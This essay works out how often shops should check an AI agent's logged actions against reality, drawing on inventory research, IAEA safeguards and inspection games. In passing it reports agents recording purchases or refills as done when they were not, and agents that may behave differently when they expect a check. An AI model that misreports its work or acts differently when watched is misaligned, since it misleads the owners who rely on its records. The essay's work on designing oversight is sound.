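| The agent ignored an error | The log has an error and no later success |
| The agent looked up a supplier's price and reported an order | The log has no call that places an order |
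| The agent entered a delivery because it was due | There is no invoice, and sales later stop |
| An employee pressed "confirm" and left the cans in the back room | None at first, but sales stop once the shelf is empty |
| Nobody made the fridge check that an employee confirmed | None |

When the employee leaves the cans in the back room, the agent receives the same confirmation as after a real refill. No monitor can detect the difference from the agent's log, wording or internal state. Only a later consequence can raise suspicion, and by then customers have found the shelf empty.

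Even when a record is probably wrong, the software should send an employee to look at the shelf instead of changing the record. Of 100 shelves that each have a 74% chance of being empty, about 26 still have stock. Setting all 100 records to zero would make those 26 wrong, and the software might then order goods that the shop already has.

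## How often to reconcile as errors become costlier

Frequent checks take up staff time, while infrequent ones leave false entries in the record for longer. Many companies choose an interval by rule of thumb. Kök and Shang (2007), in *Inspection and Replenishment Policies for Systems with Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, quote an operations manager at EMC², a maker of data storage equipment, whose plant counted its most important items every month. Each count occupied about 100 workers for an eight-hour shift. The manager wasn't sure the monthly count was necessary, because some of the items already had accurate records.

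### The basic rule

Suppose false entries arise at a steady rate of $L$ a day, and each costs $h$ pounds a day until someone finds it. Each reconciliation costs $c$ pounds and finds them all. If the business reconciles every $T$ days, reconciliation costs $c/T$ pounds a day.

During each interval, $LT$ false entries build up. One that arises just after a check lasts for almost $T$ days, and one that arises just before the next check lasts for almost none, so the average is $T/2$. The entries from one interval therefore cost $LT \times h \times T/2$, or $LhT/2$ a day. The total daily cost is

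$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{LhT}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval grows, and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{Lh}}$$

Shops use the same calculation to decide how much to order at a time, with the cost of a delivery in place of $c$ and the cost of storing goods in place of $h$.

In the invented example, the agent records 400 actions a day, and we assume that 0.5% of them are false, so $L = 2$ false entries a day. Each false entry costs the shops £3 of profit a day, and a reconciliation costs £75 (five hours of work at £15 an hour). The best interval between reconciliations is then $\sqrt{150/6} = 5$ days. The table shows how this interval changes as errors become costlier.

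| Daily cost of one false entry | Best interval | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| £3 | 5 days | £30 |
| £12 | 2.5 days | £60 |
| £75 | 1 day | £150 |
| £300 | half a day | £300 |

When errors cost 100 times as much, the shops should check only ten times as often. They then spend ten times as much on checks, and each false entry lasts a tenth as long.

The formula requires a reconciliation to cost the same however many actions it covers. That is roughly true of counting shelves, because one count shows the combined effect of a week's refills, but not of phoning suppliers about each order. If each action adds a fixed amount to the bill, though, the best interval doesn't change, because the shops pay that amount once per action whether they check daily or weekly. The added amount does affect whether checking every action is worthwhile.

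### The square root in a fuller model

In Kök and Shang's model, a business decides in each period whether to count a product and how much to order. Random errors raise or lower the physical stock without changing the record, and customers who find no stock wait until more arrives. Kök and Shang calculated the best decisions for 72 combinations of costs and demand, each over 24 periods.

When a count cost eight times as much, the average interval between counts grew from 5.6 periods to 16.5, a factor of 2.9. This is close to the basic rule's prediction of 2.8, the square root of 8.

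The cost of a shortage had much less effect. An almost eightfold rise shortened the interval only from 12.2 periods to 9.7. When shortages are costly, the business holds more spare stock, which also protects it from errors in the record. By the standard formula for spare stock, the harm from a given amount of error rises by only about 56%. The square root of 1.56 is 1.25, close to the ratio of the two intervals (1.26). The $h$ in the basic rule should therefore be the harm that remains after precautions such as spare stock. A shop can keep extra beans in case a refill is missed, but it has no similar protection against a missed fridge check.

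Larger errors also called for more frequent counts, and so did steadier demand. When a product's sales swing widely from day to day, the shop already needs spare stock, and a small error in the record adds little to the uncertainty.

The next table shows how much more each policy cost, on average, than running the same business with perfect records.

| Policy | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible decisions | 6.3% |
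| Count at the best fixed interval, and order extra as errors build up | 6.8% |
| Count at the best fixed interval, and order as if the record were right | 8.1% |
| Never count, but order extra as errors build up | 12.2% |
| Never count, and order as if the record were right | 21.5% |
| Count at the worst fixed interval, and order extra as errors build up | 49.3% |
| Count every period | 78.5% |

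A fixed schedule adds almost nothing to the cost if the interval is right. Since never counting added only 12.2%, most of the 49.3% added by the worst interval must come from counting too often. These results don't show that a shop can safely stop counting, because errors in the model average zero and have only 24 periods to build up. Theft and false success reports mostly push the record in one direction, and in Kang and Gershwin's simulations, extra stock only delayed the resulting shortages.

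These figures also help to estimate what sensors are worth. Perfect records would cut costs by about 18% for a business that ignores its errors, but by only about 6% for one that already counts and orders well, so a shop that compares radio tags with doing nothing will overvalue them.

Workers discover some errors without a count, as when they go to collect goods that aren't there. Kök and Shang point out that a manager who learns from such cases has a reason to order slightly less, because a shortage serves as a free inspection.

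Simple schedules also do well outside retail. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites studies of single deteriorating structural components. In those studies, inspecting at regular intervals, or whenever the estimated chance of failure passed a fixed level, cost about as much as the optimal plan.

Chehrazi (2025), in *Exact Characterization of the Jointly Optimal Restocking and Auditing Policy*, studied a shop that loses stock without noticing and must decide when to restock and when to audit. A threshold rule is optimal for restocking but not for auditing. One possible reason is that an audit is most useful when the shop is unsure what it has in stock. If the shelf is almost certainly empty, the shop can order more without looking. In practice, a threshold may work almost as well for auditing, given how well a simple one did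 in the study by Bassamboo and colleagues.

### Different intervals for different groups

The basic rule assumes errors can build up without limit. That suits an agent's log, where every new action can add another false entry. But once a stock record is wrong, another error may change the size of the gap without adding another wrong record.

In *Group‐level information decay and inventory inspection*, Chuang, Oliva and Kumar (2022) model how the records of a group of products become inaccurate between inspections. They used a retailer's correction records to estimate the hazard rate, the rate at which correct records become wrong. Their inspection policy did better than both the retailer's own routine and a standard industry method.

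The British grocery figures give a rough idea of such a rate. About 35% of records were correct after an average of 151 days. If each correct record has the same chance of going wrong every day, a record stays correct for 145 days on average, and half are wrong after about 100 days.

This limits how much a count can save. If a wrong record costs the shop 1p a day, correcting it saves 1p a day until the record goes wrong again, or £1.45 on average. A count that costs more than £1.45 per product would never pay for itself, however long the shop waited. Under the basic rule, a count always pays for itself if the shop waits long enough, because the harm keeps growing.

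Chuang and colleagues also show that a retailer can gain by choosing the groups and their inspections together. The invented example shows why. Suppose 20 of the 400 daily actions involve chilled food, and a false entry among them costs £31.50 a day, while a false entry among the other 380 costs £1.50. The average is still £3. If the chilled goods cost £5 to reconcile and everything else £70, the basic rule gives these intervals:

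| Group | False entries a day | Best interval | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled food | 0.1 | 1.8 days | £5.60 |
| Everything else | 1.9 | 7 days | £20 |

The total is £25.60 a day instead of £30, although the shops have the same errors and staff. Value classes in cycle counting are based on similar reasoning, but the rule also accounts for how often each group has errors and how much it costs to check.

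### Checks that miss errors

So far, each reconciliation has found every false entry. Suppose instead that it finds each one with probability $d$, and that a missed entry has the same chance of being found next time. An entry then waits $T/2$ on average for its first check and needs $1/d$ checks in total, so it lasts for

$$\frac{T}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{d} - 1\right)T = T\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

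days. Replacing $T/2$ with this in the daily cost gives a new best interval:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{Lh\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

| Share of errors found per check | Best interval | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 days | £30 |
| 80% | 4.1 days | £37 |
| 50% | 2.9 days | £52 |

A check that misses many errors has to be run more often, but a better check may cost less overall. A £75 check that finds half of the errors leads to the same daily cost as a £225 check that finds them all, so the shops could spend up to three times as much on the better check.

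As with radio tags, repeating a check helps only if its misses are random. Errors that a method can never find keep costing money however often the shops use it, so they also need an occasional check of another kind, such as a blind count.

### Harm that grows, and harm that starts late

An error can do more damage each day than the day before. The false bean order, for example, first emptied the shelf and then distorted the agent's sales forecast. Suppose a false entry that lasts $t$ days costs $gt^2$ pounds in total, so that lasting twice as long makes it four times as costly. The total daily cost becomes

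$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{LgT^2}{3}$$

and the best interval is

$$T = \sqrt[3]{\frac{3c}{2Lg}}$$

With $g$ at 60p, an entry that lasts five days costs £15, the same as in the basic example, and the best interval is 4.5 days. If errors cost 100 times as much, the best interval falls to about one day, not half a day. A smaller change in the schedule is enough for this more dangerous kind of error because halving the interval cuts the harm to a quarter instead of a half.

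In this case, however, checking too rarely is a worse mistake than checking too often. Doubling the best interval raises the total cost by 67%, compared with 25% under the basic rule, while halving it raises the total cost by 42%. A shop that is unsure of the best interval should therefore check more often.

Other errors do no harm at first. If someone had discovered the missing bean order by Tuesday morning, a new order would have arrived before the shelf was empty. Suppose every false entry is harmless for $D$ days and then costs $h$ a day. The best interval is

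$$T = \sqrt{D^2 + \frac{2c}{Lh}}$$

If an error does no harm for its first day, the interval is 5.1 days when errors cost £3 a day, almost the same as before. When they cost £300 a day, the interval is 1.1 days instead of half a day, and the total daily cost is £71 instead of £300. As $h$ grows, the second term under the root shrinks towards zero and $T$ approaches $D$. When errors are very costly, the shops need to know how long they have before the harm begins and to check within that time, but they no longer need a good estimate of the cost.

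### A schedule for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets its inspection targets in this way. Each country reports how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors compare the reports with the material. According to the IAEA (2014), the targets depend on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the time needed to make the metal parts:

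| Material | Time to make metal parts | Target for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Most of the targets match the upper end of the conversion time. Metal is an exception, because a country could finish the weapon parts about three weeks before a monthly inspection found anything missing. The estimates leave out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon, and they assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs.

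The IAEA also varies how thorough its checks are, aiming for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detecting a diversion depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. An earlier edition of its glossary allows longer intervals between checks in countries where the agency has concluded that everything has been declared. In terms of the basic rule, that conclusion lowers the expected rate of false entries.

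The one-month target is still in use. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran then suspended cooperation. On 30 July, the agency told Iran in a letter that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, roughly ten times the amount from which it considers a bomb possible.

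The check was still overdue in June 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency could no longer state how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, and had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the affected sites. After a long gap, inspectors have to work out what happened in between as well as compare the record with the stock. In a shop, a week of sales and refills may likewise make one false entry hard to trace. The cost of a reconciliation, $c$, can therefore rise with the interval, which is a reason to check sooner than the basic rule suggests.

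Inspections also need to be hard to predict. The IAEA makes some unannounced inspections at random times, and at some sites the operator files time-stamped declarations that it can't withdraw, which inspectors then check at random. The shops could do this with the agent's entries, but random timing lets false entries last longer. If checks come at completely random times, every five days on average, a false entry lasts five days on average, compared with 2.5 under a fixed five-day schedule, because more entries fall into the long gaps. Making one check at a random time within each five-day block raises the average only to 2.9 days. An employee who wanted to skip refills could still guess that a check on Monday makes another on Tuesday less likely, but couldn't rule it out.

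### A limit on unverified value

The basic rule minimises average cost and assumes that errors arrive one at a time at a steady rate. A software fault could instead make every entry false from the moment the fault begins. To limit the damage, the shops can cap the total value of actions recorded between reconciliations.

Suppose an average action involves goods worth £25, so the agent records £10,000 a day, and the owner sets a cap of £50,000. The shops then have to reconcile every five days, the same interval as before. The two rules diverge when the agent's activity changes:

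| Actions a day | Interval under the basic rule | Interval under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days | 20 days |
| 400 | 5 days | 5 days |
| 1,600 | 2.5 days | 1.25 days |
| 4,000 | 1.6 days | 0.5 days |

As activity rises, the cap shortens the interval in proportion to activity, while the basic rule shortens it in proportion to the square root of activity. The shops can use whichever interval is shorter. Ordinary errors determine the schedule at 100 actions a day, but the possible loss from a single fault determines it at 4,000.

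The cap should measure what the business could lose, which may differ from the price of the goods. A recorded disposal of six expired salads uses little of a £50,000 allowance, but a customer might become ill if the salads were never thrown away.

### When to check every action

A later check can't undo permanent harm. If the agent confirms a delivery and the shop pays a supplier that then disappears, discovering the missing cans on Friday doesn't recover the money. Someone has to check such an action before the next step that depends on it, so the payment should wait until an employee has counted the cans.

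For a single action, let $p$ be the chance that the entry is false, $d$ the chance that the check reveals this, $H$ the loss the check would then avoid, and $k$ the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile if

$$k < p\,d\,H$$

Suppose a two-minute check costs 50p in employee time and never misses an error. If 0.5% of entries are false, the check is worth doing only when a false entry could lose the shop more than £100. A £60 payment for beans isn't worth checking, because the expected loss is only 30p. If a false disposal entry could cost £5,000 through illness and legal claims, the expected loss is £25, so the shop should check every disposal. If the check catches only 80% of false entries, the threshold rises to £125.

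Checking every action immediately can also be cheaper than periodic reconciliation when the harm is reversible. At 50p each, 400 checks cost £200 a day. In the basic example, reconciling every five days costs only £30 a day, including the harm from errors. But if each false entry costs £300 a day, the best reconciliation schedule costs £300 a day, and checking every action saves £100 a day. The two methods cost the same when a false entry costs about £133 a day.

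Immediate checks also delay the next step, which matters if a customer is waiting, and they raise false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of genuine actions, it would stop about four of the 400 daily actions by mistake, compared with two that should be stopped. Sending each rejected action to a second person would add little work at this volume, although the action would have to wait longer.

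### How good the estimates must be

The cost of a reconciliation is easy to measure, but the other inputs are not. Fortunately, the square root also softens mistakes. If the shops use an interval that is $r$ times the best one, the basic rule's total cost rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

An estimate of $h$ or $L$ that is four times too high or too low changes the interval by a factor of two.

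| Error in the estimate of $h$ or $L$ | Error in the interval | Extra total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 6% |
| 4 times | 2 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 74% |
| 100 times | 10 times | 405% |

The rate of false entries is usually known well enough to choose how often to reconcile. In the earlier sampling example, three false entries in 300 checks are consistent with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2.9%. If the shops assume 1%, their total cost will be at most about a third higher than necessary for any true rate in that range. However, a new model or supplier can change the rate suddenly, and it may also rise as people withdraw from the work and stop correcting mistakes they notice.

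It is harder to measure how many errors a check misses, because nobody sees them. One way to estimate this is to use the times in an agent's log. If each reconciliation found every false entry, all the ones it found would have been made since the previous reconciliation. If a fifth of them are older, earlier checks must have missed those, and if the rate of false entries is steady, each check finds about 80% of the false entries present. This estimate leaves out errors that the reconciliation method can never find, but planted faults can reveal them. A shop can't estimate its ordinary stock errors this way, because unnoticed theft leaves no date in the stock record.

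The daily harm, $h$, is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on what would have happened if the record had been right. Nobody records the sales a shop loses when a shelf is empty. Chuang and colleagues developed a way to estimate such unseen costs from information the retailer already had, but past data can easily omit the rare cases that matter most.

Suppose one false entry in 1,000 costs £3,000 a day instead of £3. This doubles the average harm to about £6 a day per false entry and shortens the best interval from 5 days to 3.5. At two false entries a day, there is a 48% chance that a year's records contain no such case. Ignoring these entries and keeping the five-day interval would raise the average cost by only 6%, but each one would last 2.5 days on average and cost £7,500. Reconciling every 3.5 days would reduce that only to about £5,300. If the shops can tell in advance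 which actions could cause such expensive errors, they should check those before the next step and leave the rest on the ordinary schedule.

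## How reconciliation should change with an agent's autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how many actions it takes, and how consequential they are, before any human review or independent check. Autonomy affects four things a shop can measure, though it isn't itself a term in the formula for the reconciliation interval. A more autonomous agent usually takes more actions a day, and fewer people are around to notice its errors by chance. It makes more decisions that rely on its own earlier entries. If a business runs several copies of the same model, one fault can appear in all of them.

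### More actions a day

If the agent in the invented example goes from 400 actions a day to 1,600 at the same false rate of 0.5%, the best interval under the basic rule falls from 5 days to 2.5. The total daily cost doubles from £30 to £60, so the cost per action halves.

The false rate may not stay the same, though. Andon Labs let about 25 Fortune journalists send requests to an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before the event. This is one anecdote and gives no error rate. But if four times the work also doubled the share of false entries, the best interval would be 1.8 days instead of 2.5. A shop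 that gives its agent more work should therefore measure the false rate again.

### People who happen to notice

The basic rule assumes that nobody finds false entries between reconciliations. In a shop with staff, people find some of them while doing other work. An employee who goes to the back room for chickpeas may see 24 cans of beans that should be on the shelf.

Suppose staff notice each false entry at a rate of $m$ a day, so that without any reconciliation it would stay hidden for $1/m$ days on average. An entry made $s$ days before the next reconciliation then stays hidden for an average of $(1-e^{-ms})/m$ days. Averaging this over every $s$ from 0 to $T$ gives

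$$\frac{1}{m}\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-mT}}{mT}\right)$$

With $m = 1$ and a five-day interval, an error stays hidden for an average of 0.8 days with the staff and 2.5 days without them. If there are two false entries a day and each causes £3 of harm for every day it stays hidden, the harm averages £4.80 a day with the staff and £15 without them.

The best interval changes too. The table keeps the other figures from the basic example, including £75 for each reconciliation.

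| Average time for staff to notice an error | Best interval | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | no scheduled reconciliation | £6 |
| 3 days | no scheduled reconciliation | £18 |
| 5 days | 8.4 days | £24 |
| 10 days | 6.1 days | £27 |
| Nobody notices | 5 days | £30 |

If staff notice errors within a day on average, the harm without reconciliation is only £6 a day, so a £75 check can't pay for itself. Scheduled checks become worthwhile once staff take longer than $\sqrt{c/(Lh)}$ days on average to notice an error, which here is 3.5 days.

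Removing people can therefore matter as much as adding actions. Starting from the top row, four times as many actions would raise the cost from £6 to £24 a day if staff noticed errors just as quickly. Removing the staff instead would raise it to £30. In practice the two changes interact, because the same staff can't watch four times as many entries equally well. If they took four days to notice each error instead of one, the shops would need to reconcile every 3.2 days, at a total cost of £53 a day.

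A business that replaces staff with an agent sees the saving in wages immediately, but its accounts don't show the loss of the inspections those staff did at no extra cost.

The formula treats all errors as equally easy to notice, which is optimistic. Staff may see misplaced cans within hours but never discover a missed fridge check. If they notice half of the errors within a day on average and can't see the other half, the best interval is about 7 days, even though no schedule is necessary going by the first row of the table.

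Staff who are still in the building can also stop noticing errors. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much because it has been reliable. An agent's good record may therefore lower $m$. A shop can measure this by planting false entries and timing how long it takes anyone to mention them. If the time grows from one day to five over a year, the shop needs a reconciliation schedule that it could previously do without.

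Some businesses will want an AI monitor to replace the people. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, tested whether models could spot necessary safety steps that a coding agent had skipped, such as deleting a decrypted copy of customers' invoices. The best of 14 existing models found 49% of the missing steps, and a model trained for the purpose found 58%. The study covered omissions in software work rather than false reports about shelves, but a monitor that reads a shop's logs has a similar problem because it must detect something that isn't there. The models did worse when the need for a step arose early in a run and when several steps were missing at once, so longer runs without a person may also be harder to monitor.

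### Decisions built on earlier entries

An agent with little autonomy might record a delivery and leave the next decision to a manager, while a more autonomous one also makes forecasts, sets prices and places orders itself. One false entry can then distort all of them, as the missing bean order did.

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, gives the arithmetic for a chain in which every step has to be right. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, an average of 99 will be right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only

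$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

At the 0.5% false rate in the invented example, a chain of 100 entries has a 61% chance of being entirely correct. To keep the chance of a false entry in a chain below 5%, the shops would need independent evidence at least every ten entries. This assumes that errors are independent and that each decision needs all the earlier ones to be right. Many decisions in a shop are less sensitive to errors, such as a forecast based on 30 deliveries, which is still usable if one figure is wrong.

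Finding the step that went wrong also becomes harder. Emadi proves that when an inspector sees only the final result, information about an early step fades exponentially with the number of steps after it. In one example, a chip factory has 50 production stages and 10,000 test wafers. If each stage preserves 85% of the signal about earlier ones, final tests can reveal the quality of stages up to about 47 steps back, so the factory needs at least one intermediate inspection. If each stage preserves 90%, final tests can reach back 72 steps and are enough on their own. By the same arithmetic, testing ten times as many wafers would extend the reach by only 14 steps in the 85% case.

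A shop is usually better off than the factory because it has a log and can ask about individual entries, although the physical evidence for an old entry may be gone.

Emadi finds that the number of intermediate checks has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the chain. Under the basic rule for unconnected actions, it grows only with the square root of the number of actions, so four times as many actions need twice as many reconciliations. If all steps lose information equally fast, even spacing is best. Otherwise the checks should be closest together where the loss is fastest. For the agent, this suggests a second trigger besides the calendar. The shops could count how many decisions rest on an unconfirmed entry and check the entry when the number reaches a limit.

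### Many copies of one model

Suppose the business grows to ten groups of shops, each with its own copy of the agent. Each group could keep its five-day interval if the copies made errors independently, but they share a model and probably the same instructions and tools. An update that makes the agent misread one supplier's confirmations would produce false orders in all ten groups on the same morning.

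This matters most for the limit on unverified value. Ten groups together record £100,000 of actions a day. If the owner can afford to lose £50,000 to a single fault, the limit for all the copies combined must be £50,000, which they reach in half a day.

The shops can find a shared fault sooner, without adding checks, by staggering the ones they already do. If all ten groups reconcile on Fridays, a fault that starts everywhere at once goes undetected for 2.5 days on average. If a different two groups reconcile each day, someone should find it within a day, as long as the fault is common enough to appear in every group. The other eight groups can then look for it immediately.

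Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence, as with Claudius and its manager in Project Vend. According to Emadi, parallel runs of a model whose results have a correlation of $\rho$ provide no more information than $1/\rho$ independent runs, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand runs that agree count as at most five independent runs.

### Earning fewer checks

An agent with a record of accurate entries should need less checking than a new one. Suppose an auditor checks 20 random actions a day for 15 days and finds no false entries. If 1% of entries were false, 300 checks would turn up none only about 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1%.

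If the shops had initially assumed that 4% of entries were false, they would have reconciled every 1.8 days. Now that they assume 1%, they can reconcile every 3.5 days. To lower the bound to 0.5%, they need about 600 clean checks. The bound also depends on how accurate the checks are. If checks miss a fifth of false entries, 300 clean ones show only that the rate is below about 1.2%.

An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 checks without an error only 22% of the time. A rule that relaxes checks only after a perfect run will therefore keep full checks on many agents that are reliable enough for lighter ones.

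Factories have faced this problem for decades and have detailed rules for it. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each batch of goods and accepts or refuses the whole batch. The current international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026), has switching rules that make inspection stricter when quality falls and allow less inspection when quality stays high. The table follows the chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. Its switching score is a running tally that grows as batches pass.

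| Current inspection | What happens | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 out of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | 5 batches in a row pass | Normal |
| Tightened | 5 batches fail | Stop accepting batches by sample |
| Normal | The switching score reaches 30 | Reduced |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal |

Under these rules, trust takes longer to earn than to lose, since a single failure ends reduced inspection. The standard covers more than factory goods. The final draft of its current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), lists "data or records" among the things an inspector can sample, and notes that the producer and the consumer may be two departments of one company.

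The shops could treat each day's 400 entries as a batch, check 20 of them, and fail the day if any of the 20 are false. (This is a simplification, since the standard sets sample sizes and pass marks in its own tables.) At a false rate of 0.5%, about 10% of days would fail by chance, and the chance of two or more failures in a given five days would be 7%. If the false rate rose to 7%, the share of false success reports in tau2-bench, the chance of two or more failures would be 99%. Checking 20 entries a day can thus detect a large deterioration within a week and rarely flags a good agent, but it is much less sensitive to a small deterioration.

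The new edition also adds a way to move from normal or reduced inspection to skip-lot inspection, in which some batches pass without a check. According to the final draft, the previous ten batches must meet the criteria, and the producer needs satisfactory quality controls. Inspectors still examine two batches in five, chosen at random. With the daily samples above, the shops would do 60% less checking, but if the false rate jumped to 7%, the first failed day would come after 3.3 days on average instead of 1.3.

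An agent's history of accurate entries is evidence only about the process that produced them. ISO's rules apply separately to each producer and each production process, and changing an agent's model creates a new process even if the agent keeps its name. A new tool or site also changes how false entries arise. An agent that was reliable in a shop with careful staff may record many false refills in a shop where employees press "confirm" without looking.

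Resetting everything after every change would be slow. At 20 checks a day, 300 checks for each of 12 shops would take 180 days, and the model might change again before the auditor had finished. The shops can limit the reset to the entries that the change affects. New software on the handheld devices is a reason to start again with refills, but not with supplier orders. A new model affects everything the agent does.

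### What a good average leaves out

A low overall false rate can hide a rare fault that does more harm than all the others together. If 2% of the agent's actions are disposals of expired food, a random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are genuine, the true false rate for disposals could be as high as 39% at the same level of confidence. If the shops relaxed their checks on disposals because of the overall rate, they would be relying mostly on evidence about other actions.

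Keeping a separate record for each kind of action would help. In acceptance sampling, inspectors sort faults by seriousness and set a much lower limit for the worst class. Likewise, an agent should earn fewer checks on disposals only by getting disposals right.

The shops should also keep a permanent minimum of random checks, however good the record becomes. With five checks a day, or 1,825 a year, they would have an 84% chance of finding at least one case a year of a fault that affects one entry in 1,000. These checks also give early warning if the overall fault rate changes, and they keep staff in the habit of checking.

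This reply answers only part of the objection. If a fault affects one entry in 10,000, the chance of finding a case in a year is 17%, and a single case might be ruinous. A clean record should therefore never be a reason to remove the immediate checks on actions whose failure could be ruinous.

### When someone expects the check

The intervals so far assume that errors don't depend on when checks are scheduled, but employees can skip work when they don't expect a check, and an AI agent might also behave differently when it expects one. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Agents can do this without planning to deceive anyone. Developers select them for their performance on tests, and the agencies note that this can lead agents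 to adapt their behaviour to the situation.

Game theorists study this as an inspection game. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) models an inspector who can make one secret inspection during a fixed period, which ends if the inspection is perfect. The other player, such as a factory manager who might pollute a river, chooses when to start a violation and gains from every day it lasts. No fixed inspection time is stable, because a manager who knows that the inspector comes at noon on Wednesday will start the violation just afterward.

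Take a working week of five days with a full check at the end. If the extra check always comes in the middle, someone who knows this can get away with a violation for 2.5 days. If it comes at a random time, and always finds a violation that has begun, the inspector can hold the expected delay to $1/e$ of the period, or 1.8 days, whatever the other player does. To do this, the inspector draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and makes the check after

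$$5\,(1-e^{-u})$$

days. Half of these checks come in the first two days and the rest by early on the fourth. None come later, because the full check is then close.

For ordinary errors, random timing again means a longer delay than a fixed check in the middle of the week:

| Extra check in a five-day week | Average delay if someone exploits the timing | Average delay for errors that arise at random |
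|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 2.5 days |
| Always in the middle | 2.5 days | 1.25 days |
| Random, as above | 1.8 days | 1.5 days |

The shops would detect ordinary errors a quarter of a day later, but the worst-case delay would fall by 0.7 days. That seems a reasonable trade for an agent whose behaviour nobody fully understands, but not for a thermometer. By Rothenstein and Zamir's formula, the best achievable delay rises from 1.8 days to 2.2 if the surprise check misses a fifth of violations and never raises a false alarm.

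*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other player can count. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other player complies as long as inspections remain. The shops can therefore announce that checks are random, but shouldn't let anyone work out that this week's checks are over.

A field experiment in Chile suggests that people learn inspectors' habits. The government bans sales of hake, an overfished species, every September. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*) worked with the fisheries service to vary how often and how predictably inspectors visited street markets. They sent researchers posing as shoppers to find out what vendors really sold. Many vendors hid the hake but still sold it, or kept it on ice and claimed they had bought it in August. Unpredictable visits reduced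 true sales much more than regular ones. More frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned the routine sooner and became better at hiding the fish.

Adding more checks that people can anticipate may therefore teach them how to pass. The inspectors' records would not have shown this, because a stall with hake hidden under the counter looks the same as a stall with none. The vendors were people trying to earn a living, so their reactions don't show how an AI agent would react, but they are a better guide to how the employees who confirm its refills would.

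Even with people, whether random inspections are best depends on the task and on how precise the inspections are. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models a worker who loses the job after failing an inspection. Random inspections are the cheapest way to keep the worker honest when the main task is to avoid a breakdown, and regular ones are cheapest when it is to achieve a breakthrough. Keeping stock records accurate is closer to avoiding a breakdown. But if inspections are very imprecise, regular ones are best for both tasks, because two inspections in quick succession would probably give the same result. If their precision is intermediate, the best plan leaves a fixed gap after each inspection before the next can happen.

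The threat of dismissal may mean nothing to an AI agent, so this model may not apply to it. Whatever the agent's motives, the timetable must stay out of the calendars, inboxes and staff rotas it can read, for the same reason that samples are drawn only after it has made its entries.

### What the guidance says about frequency

The Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) summary of the six agencies' guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, monitor them continuously and keep human oversight. It does not say how often people should make checks. Staff need a schedule for counting shelves because they can't do it continuously, as software can when monitoring a log.

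One scenario in the full guidance shows why a single review isn't enough. An organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when deploying it, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes control of a minor tool the agent uses and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because the agent's identity is genuine.

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May with case studies and new advice, including on automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA, the regulator responsible for the framework, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends "regularly auditing human oversight" but doesn't specify how often. The shops would benefit from such audits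 because they would reveal a fall in $m$.

A checkpoint based on an action's consequences doesn't need to run at set intervals. In the second phase of Project Vend, for example, Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser but no way to pay, so a human had to approve every purchase.

No single interval between checks suits every business. In the examples, with the same agent and the same rate of false entries, the best interval ranges from half a day to no scheduled checks, depending on what an error costs and who else is looking. But a regulator could ask businesses to state their interval and the figures behind it: how many actions the agent takes, what share of checked entries were false, how long planted errors went unnoticed, and what a day's delay would cost. Without those figures, an owner has no basis for calling the checks regular enough.
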